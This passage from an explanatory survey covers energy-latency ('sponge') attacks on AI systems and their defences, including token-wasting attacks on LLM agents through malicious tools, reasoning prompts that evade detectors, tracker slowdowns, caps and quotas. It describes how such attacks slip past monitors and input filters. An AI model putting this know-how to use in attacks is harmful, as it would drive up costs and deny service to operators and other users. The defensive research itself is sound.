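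The bill rises by less than the factor of 658 for output tokens, because providers also charge for input. An ordinary question might take two turns, in which the model reads 1,000 tokens each time and writes 87 in total. At the prices above, it would cost about 0.11 cents. Under attack, the model writes 57,255 tokens over six calls and rereads everything so far at each turn. The writing costs 8.6 cents and the reading about 10.4, so the bill is 19 cents, about 170 times as much. Discounts for text that the model has already processed would lower this. A company whose agents handle 10,000 such questions a day would pay about $1,900 instead of $11 if all of them were attacked.

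Energy use rose by 100 to 560 times. Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, used 3,159 watt-hours on one set of tests under attack, instead of 5.63. If these totals cover all 261 questions in the set, each attacked question used about 12 watt-hours, most of the energy in a phone battery. Energy use rose by a larger factor than token count for Llama (561 against 315) but by a smaller factor for Mistral (535 against 658), so token count is only a rough guide to energy use.

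The attack also slowed other users' requests. Zhou and colleagues ran the attacked agents 25 at a time alongside an ordinary workload, on a machine with eight H200 datacentre GPUs. The ordinary workload's throughput fell by about half on average, and by 65% in one case. The KV cache was at most 74% full, up from less than 1%, so it probably never blocked new requests as in Fill and Squeeze. More likely, the attacked agents slowed the other work by keeping the chips busy. The GPUs and energy readings were real, but the agent was emulated and its tools returned prepared answers, so a commercial agent might behave differently. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes a similar attack on agents built with the OpenClaw software.

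A malicious tool could also give an agent false results. An attacker gains no money directly by wasting tokens, so the most likely motive is to harm a competitor or a particular company. The attack's advantage is that it is hard to notice. Software that checked the agent's behaviour for signs of danger flagged fewer than 3% of these attacks, because the extra steps looked like part of the task.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

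None of these papers documents an outage or a bill that someone deliberately caused with inputs that create extra work. Zhou and colleagues and Li and colleagues worked on isolated machines. The test on Azure's translator used a commercial service, but the researchers measured only their own requests, not whether other users had to wait.

Security organisations take the risk seriously. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for language model applications. Like MITRE's entry for sponge examples, the listing isn't evidence of real attacks.

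An operator could also mistake such an attack for legitimate use. A flood of requests shows up in traffic counts, and a stolen account shows up when its owner receives the bill. But requests with long answers look like those of customers with difficult questions, and they fill the memory in the same way. To tell them apart, a provider would have to record how many tokens each request produced and how long it held its share of the KV cache, then check whether a few accounts or tools caused most of the load.

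## Can the worst case be capped at an acceptable cost?

The cut-off that Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2021 needs no new hardware. Before release, engineers set a limit on time or energy somewhat above what the model uses on ordinary inputs. The system then returns an error for any input that reaches the limit.

Their own results show what this would achieve. On the WMT18 German translator, an ordinary text used 28.4 joules and a sponge example 875. With a cut-off of 85 joules, the sponge example could use only 85. The largest possible amplification factor for energy is then

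cut-off / ordinary energy = 85 / 28.4 ≈ 3

instead of 31. It doesn't fall to 1, because the system has already spent the 85 joules when it gives up.

Shumailov and colleagues expect a cut-off to be enough in many battery-draining attacks. The hypothetical device from earlier, with its 15 watt-hour battery, lasts 15 hours in normal use. If its software abandons any inference that reaches twice the ordinary energy, the accelerator's average power can rise from 0.25 watts to at most 0.5 watts, and the battery lasts at least 12 hours. The owner loses the answers to the abandoned inputs but keeps a working device. This assumes that the attacker can't also make the device run more inferences.

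A car with a cut-off still needs worst-case capacity and a safe fallback, because it has to keep steering when the software abandons a frame. A fallback changes the harm instead of removing it, since an attacker who can trigger it can stop the car at will. Gu and colleagues warn in their survey that a safety fallback can itself become a target. Stopping is still much better than driving on camera data that is a second old.

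A cut-off also works only if hostile inputs use clearly more energy than ordinary ones. On the simulated chip, photographs used an average of 51.7 millijoules on ResNet-18, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the best sponge image used 53.4. A cut-off three standard deviations above the average would only just catch that image, after the chip had done nearly all the work. On DenseNet-161, the best sponge image was 2.7 standard deviations above the average, so the same rule would miss it. The harm is small in both cases, because these images raise energy use by only 2–3%.

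Running time is awkward to limit because the same input takes longer on a hot or busy chip. *TrackShield* therefore bases its defence on counts. A trigger based on time would need new settings for each device and would go off whenever the chip throttled. A limit on tokens, boxes or tracks works the same on every chip, but engineers must measure how long the permitted work takes on each one.

### Which limits guarantee a maximum

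For models that reason in text before they answer, Gu and colleagues compare four ways of controlling the length and what each one guarantees:

| Control | Example | Reported effect | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software stops the model at a fixed number of tokens | Any token limit | Depends on the limit | A maximum |
| The software stops when more reasoning is unlikely to help | Conformal Thinking | Not tested against attacks | Statistical, under stated assumptions |
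| Training makes the model reason more briefly | CoT-Valve | 741 tokens cut to 225 on school mathematics | None |
| The prompt asks the model to be brief | Concise CoT | Answers about 48% shorter | None |

Only the token limit sets a maximum that holds for every input. Statistical guarantees usually assume that new questions resemble the ones used to set the stopping rule, but an attacker can write questions that don't. An instruction to be brief is even weaker, because the model may ignore it and a customer who writes the whole prompt can leave it out.

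Shorter reasoning saves money on ordinary questions, but it widens the gap between ordinary use and the token limit, which an attacker can exploit. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, an attack that reaches the limit increases the work 13-fold if an ordinary question uses 741 tokens, and 44-fold if training cuts that figure to 225. The attack uses no more energy than before, but a provider that uses the saving to put more customers on each server has less room to absorb it. To keep the gap from widening, the provider would have to lower the limit along with the average.

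Another option is to detect hostile prompts and refuse them. ReasoningBomb reports that 98.4% to 99.8% of its puzzle-like prompts got past the three kinds of detector it tested. A token limit applies to every prompt, so a prompt can't evade it by looking innocent. But the limit also restricts honest customers whose questions need more tokens than it allows.

### What a token limit costs honest customers

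If a service receives 1,000 questions, of which 980 need 1,000 tokens and 20 need 12,000, the model writes 1.22 million tokens without a limit. A limit of 8,000 tokens per answer reduces this to 1.14 million, about 7% fewer. However, the 20 customers with the hardest questions get no finished answer, and the provider still pays for 160,000 tokens of abandoned reasoning. If they all try again, the service does more work than it would have done without the limit.

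The token limit is worth having because it shortens attacks. A prompt that would have produced 30,000 tokens now stops at 8,000. But the operator has to set the limit without knowing how many tokens the next legitimate question will need.

Gu and colleagues prefer limits that adapt to a question's difficulty. These limits treat hard questions more fairly, but they depend on an estimate of difficulty, and an attacker can write prompts that seem difficult. An adaptive limit therefore also needs a fixed maximum.

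A limit is easier to choose when the task has a plausible maximum. A translation is rarely many times longer than the original, so a limit of 200 tokens would have cut off none of the United Nations sentences described earlier. A road scene contains a limited number of vehicles and pedestrians. A proof or a large programming task has no comparable maximum.

### Limiting the work of a tracker

*TrackShield* measures both the benefits and the drawbacks of a limit in unusual detail. It defends the ByteTrack tracker against *SlowTrack*, the attack that fills a tracker's memory with phantom objects. ByteTrack compares its stored tracks with new boxes in three steps per image. One part of the defence, called the guard, limits how many tracks and boxes may enter each step.

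Suppose, as a made-up example, that an attack leaves 1,700 tracks in memory and the detector reports 300 boxes. Comparing every track with every box takes 510,000 comparisons. If the guard allows at most 60 tracks and 40 boxes into each step, the three steps together can't exceed 7,200 comparisons, whatever the attacker does. The real limits are set at the 99th percentile of the track and box counts on ordinary video, so each limit should affect about one ordinary image in a hundred.

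The rest of the defence relies on a monitor that checks six quantities for signs of an attack, including the number of tracks, its growth rate, and the share of tracks matched to a box. It compares each quantity with its recent level instead of a fixed threshold, because twelve tracks would be unusual on an empty road and normal at a busy junction. When the readings look abnormal, the software creates fewer new tracks. If they stay abnormal, it deletes tracks that are very new or match poorly.

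The tests ran on the Jetson AGX Orin, the vehicle computer on which the attack had slowed tracking about 43-fold. Gu and colleagues give the figure for the guard alone:

| | Tracking time under attack |
|---|---|
| No defence | 139.90 ms |
| Guard only | 12.62 ms |
| Guard and monitor | 6.27 ms |

With the full defence, the slowest 1% of images took at least 48.8 milliseconds in the whole pipeline, down from 190.9. The share of images that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. The defence added about 1 millisecond per image.

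The loss in tracking accuracy on ordinary video depends on how sensitive the monitor is. At a cautious setting, the tracker's MOTA score fell by about one point (1.06 according to *TrackShield*, 0.97 according to the survey). At the most aggressive setting, it fell from 57.19 to 14.70 without any attack, presumably because the software was blocking or deleting real objects. The guard doesn't depend on this setting and provides most of the protection by itself, so a cautious designer could install it and either keep the monitor at a low sensitivity or leave the monitor out.

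Neither part makes the tracker's output reliable during an attack. The phantom boxes still reach the tracker, so its results may be badly wrong even though they arrive on time. *TrackShield* aims only to keep the tracker responsive. A car would still need a way to detect nonsensical output and switch to a fallback.

A simpler limit, placed between the detector and the tracker, looks like a poor trade-off. Against the weaker attack in *TrackFlood*, with pixel changes of at most 8, it reduced the slowdown of the whole pipeline from 1.08–1.17 times to 1.01–1.03 times. On the RT-DETR detector, that setting let through only 42% of the detections in ordinary images, yet it didn't help any image meet the 33-millisecond deadline with ByteTrack, because the attack at this strength had caused none to miss it.

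### Limiting strangers

Limits on shared services must also divide the available work between customers. *GateDrain*, the attack that makes a small model send images to a shared cloud model, comes with a defence that Gu and colleagues call Bounded Escalation. It limits how many images each customer may send to the cloud, without trying to recognise altered ones.

Each customer has an allowance that refills at 0.69 images per second and never holds more than 5. In one minute, a customer can therefore send at most

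5 + 0.69 × 60 ≈ 46 images

An ordinary customer in the test sends about 28, so the limit rarely affects honest use. The service also reserves half of its 64 places for signed-in customers and serves them first. When it refuses an image, the customer gets the small model's answer.

Attackers can get around the individual allowance by opening more accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. In the test, 25 attackers spread their requests across 250 accounts. Each account sent about 6 images a minute to the cloud, far below the allowance, but together they sent 1,500. The limits protected signed-in customers, with only 0.1% of their cloud requests taking longer than 100 milliseconds, compared with 90.5% for honest customers who hadn't signed in.

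An optional limit on the total number of images accepted from strangers fixes the delay. It admits at most 20 + 14.95 × 60 ≈ 917 a minute, however many accounts they open. In simulations using measured processing times, the 99th-percentile delay for honest customers fell from 1.6 seconds (the survey rounds it to 1.7) to 85 milliseconds. But the service then refused 52.1% of the cloud requests from honest strangers, up from 2.8%.

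That refusal rate follows almost directly from the traffic. Honest strangers send about 360 images a minute and attackers send 1,500, for a total of 1,860. If the service can admit 917 and can't tell the two groups apart, it has to refuse about half. Doubling the attack traffic would raise the refusal rate to about 73%. The limit guarantees that the cloud model stays fast, but it lets the attacker control how many strangers can use the model.

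The damage is modest in this system because a refused customer still gets an answer from a small model. The estimated accuracy for all honest customers fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. A service without a small model would have to return an error. When nobody is attacking, the limit on strangers does almost no harm, because their normal demand is well under half of what it allows.

### Training and filtering

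Some defences try to prevent the extra work. *Can't Slow me Down* trains an object detector on attack images so that it is less likely to report objects in empty background. The training accounts for the hardware the detector will run on. According to the survey, this raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX, which is fast enough for a camera running at 30 frames per second.

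This large improvement doesn't require limiting the number of objects, so the detector can still report everything on a crowded street. But the result is an average speed against the tested attacks, and training can't guarantee a limit on the worst case. Training can also reduce accuracy. In a text classifier with early exits, a similar method lowered the average exit under attack from layer 11.49 to about layer 6, the normal level, but accuracy on ordinary text fell by 8 to 18 percentage points.

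Filtering an image before the model processes it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG, removes some of the fine pixel changes that attacks rely on. One such method, DefQ, restored early exits for more than 85% of images under the DeepSloth attack. Its designers conjectured that such filters would still work against an attacker who knew about them.

*GateDrain* provides evidence that input filters do not cap the worst case. Gu and colleagues tested twelve, including JPEG compression, added noise and random resizing, against attackers who adapted to them. Compression has no useful gradient, so the attacker replaced it with a smooth approximation while searching for pixel changes. For random filters, the attacker averaged over many random versions. Against every filter, the adapted attacks again sent at least 99.8% of images to the cloud.

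Few other defences have faced such a test. *TrackShield* uses attack images made for an undefended tracker and discusses adaptive attacks without testing them. An attacker who knew about the monitor might add phantom tracks slowly enough to shift what it treats as normal. The software excludes obviously abnormal images from its record of normal levels, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. The guard would still cap the comparisons, so its protection is easier to trust than results against attacks that ignored the defence.

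### Defences that target energy

Limits on tokens or tracks do nothing about an attack that makes the same number of operations use more energy.

Hasan and colleagues, who poisoned small models for wearable sensors, also tried pruning. Removing weights cut the extra energy from about 4 times the normal level to about 1.3 times, but reduced accuracy somewhat. Pruning should help in principle, because a smaller network has fewer operations for an attacker to restore. However, some of the readings behind these figures were zero, which makes the figures doubtful.

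Müller and Quiring's work on uniform images suggests monitoring activation sparsity and raising an alarm when an input leaves unusually few zeros. This takes little computation, but some ordinary photographs also leave few zeros. If the energy of photographs follows a bell curve, an alarm set three standard deviations above the mean goes off for about one photograph in 740. A camera that processes one image per second would raise more than 100 false alarms a day, to catch images that use perhaps 3% more energy. Repetition may be a better signal. Cinà and colleagues point out that an attacker who keeps sending the same few sponge examples is easy to catch, because the service can remember recent queries and block customers whose queries are nearly identical.

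Neither method is much use against a poisoned model. If the customer measures "ordinary" energy on the poisoned model, the measurement already includes the waste and the cut-off will be too high. Cinà and colleagues found that further training with the energy term reversed can repair a poisoned model. This needs no cut-off and could also make a clean model more efficient, but they consider it too expensive for most users.

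The most drastic defence is to switch off zero-skipping, so that every input uses about the same energy. On the simulated chip, this would raise the energy ResNet-18 uses on every photograph by about 15%, which is clearly worse than the 3% increase that sponge images cause. It would not help against poisoning, because a fully poisoned model already uses as much energy as the chip would without zero-skipping.

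Limiting the chip's power helps a battery more. If the example device's accelerator can draw only 2.5 watts instead of 5, constant activity empties the battery in 4.6 hours instead of 2.6. But a power limit doesn't cap the energy per request, and the lower clock makes each request slower.

An energy allowance gives a firmer guarantee. Suppose the operating system lets the accelerator use 1,800 joules per hour, an average of 0.5 watts. The battery then lasts at least

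15 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 12 hours

however many inputs arrive and whatever they contain. The guarantee covers the attack that a cut-off per input misses, in which someone simply sends more of them. In exchange, six minutes of constant activity at 5 watts uses up the hour's allowance, and the feature stays off until the next hour. That is acceptable for a phone's photo search, but not for a security camera, because an intruder could use up the allowance first and then walk in.

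### Constant cost and timing leaks

A defence that makes every input take the same time also protects private data. Asher and colleagues could guess private medical facts from reply times because the content of a hidden record affected how many zeros the chip could skip. If every reply takes equally long, reply times reveal nothing about the record.

A designer can achieve this by making the chip do the maximum amount of work for every input, for example by switching off zero-skipping, but that gives up the savings in both time and energy. Asher and colleagues propose padding, which delays every reply to the longest permitted time. Padding also gives up the time saving, but it uses less energy because the chip still skips zeros and draws little more than idle power while it waits.

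Padding response times doesn't prevent energy waste, because a sponge example still makes the chip do more work before the wait begins. The extra work also shows up in the chip's power draw, which someone with physical access could measure.

The overhead of padding depends on the gap between ordinary and worst-case inputs. It was about 7% on the hospital records. The translator that *NMTSloth* slowed to more than 20 seconds would have to take that long on every sentence, which would make it unusable. Padding is practical only where the worst case is already close to the average, or where a limit has brought it close.

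The same applies to object detection. Researchers have discussed a constant-time version of NMS, but *TrackShield* notes that the code released with that work implements the timing attack, not the defence. A constant-time version that always compared every pair of YOLOv5's 25,200 possible boxes would make about 317 million comparisons per image, or about 500,000 with an admission cap of 1,000 boxes. Even with a fixed number of comparisons, the running time would vary somewhat with memory access and other programs on the chip.

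### Why separate limits may not add up

Suppose a traffic camera's detector takes at most 20 milliseconds and its number-plate reader at most 10 milliseconds per car. Both stages have a limit, but if the detector reports 300 cars, the plate reader needs 3 seconds. The largest possible total is

sum over all stages of (maximum number of runs × maximum time per run)

and the designer has to know every term. Limiting the reports to 10 cars would bring the total down to 120 milliseconds, at the risk of missing real ones. Even a complete sum can be too low if the extra work heats the chip and slows every stage, or if other requests are using the same memory.

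A single stage without a limit can take up most of the running time. *TrackShield* also applied its guard to BoT-SORT-ReID, a tracker that compares the appearance of objects, and the guard worked as intended. But the software calculated an appearance record for every phantom box before the guard could act. Under attack, that step took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking.

Gu and colleagues argue for accounting across the whole system, since an attacker can stay just below every separate limit and still overload the system. One way would be to give each request a single allowance of time or energy that all stages share, with enough reserved for the fallback. They surveyed defences and found none shown to limit an attack's work across a whole system. *TrackShield* comes closest, because its designers measured delays and missed deadlines for the whole pipeline, but its guard covers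 only the comparison of tracks with boxes.

### What NIST, OWASP and MITRE recommend

In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues complained that a draft on attacks against machine learning from NIST, the American standards institute, mentioned availability but gave no examples. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of such attacks does list energy-latency attacks as a type of attack on availability. It provides a common vocabulary and describes possible countermeasures, but it doesn't limit the energy or time an input may use.

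OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption gives more practical recommendations, including rate limits and quotas for each user, time limits on resource-intensive operations, a limit on queued actions, and systems that keep part of their function under heavy load. These are mostly hard limits, in line with the evidence above. OWASP wrote them for language model applications, where a quota on requests doesn't limit how much work one request causes, so an operator also has to count tokens.

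MITRE's catalogue recommends limiting the number of queries to counter cost harvesting. This helps against a flood of queries and slows a black-box search for sponge examples, but it does little against an attacker who already has a few that work.

None of these documents gives an engineer a test that a product can pass or fail. To make such a test possible, Gu and colleagues suggest that researchers report what the attacker can access, how much extra work the attack causes, the ordinary resource use it is compared with, the effect on the whole system, and whether any limit was in force. When a paper tests attacks only on software without its usual limits, engineers have to guess how much of the slowdown would remain in a product.
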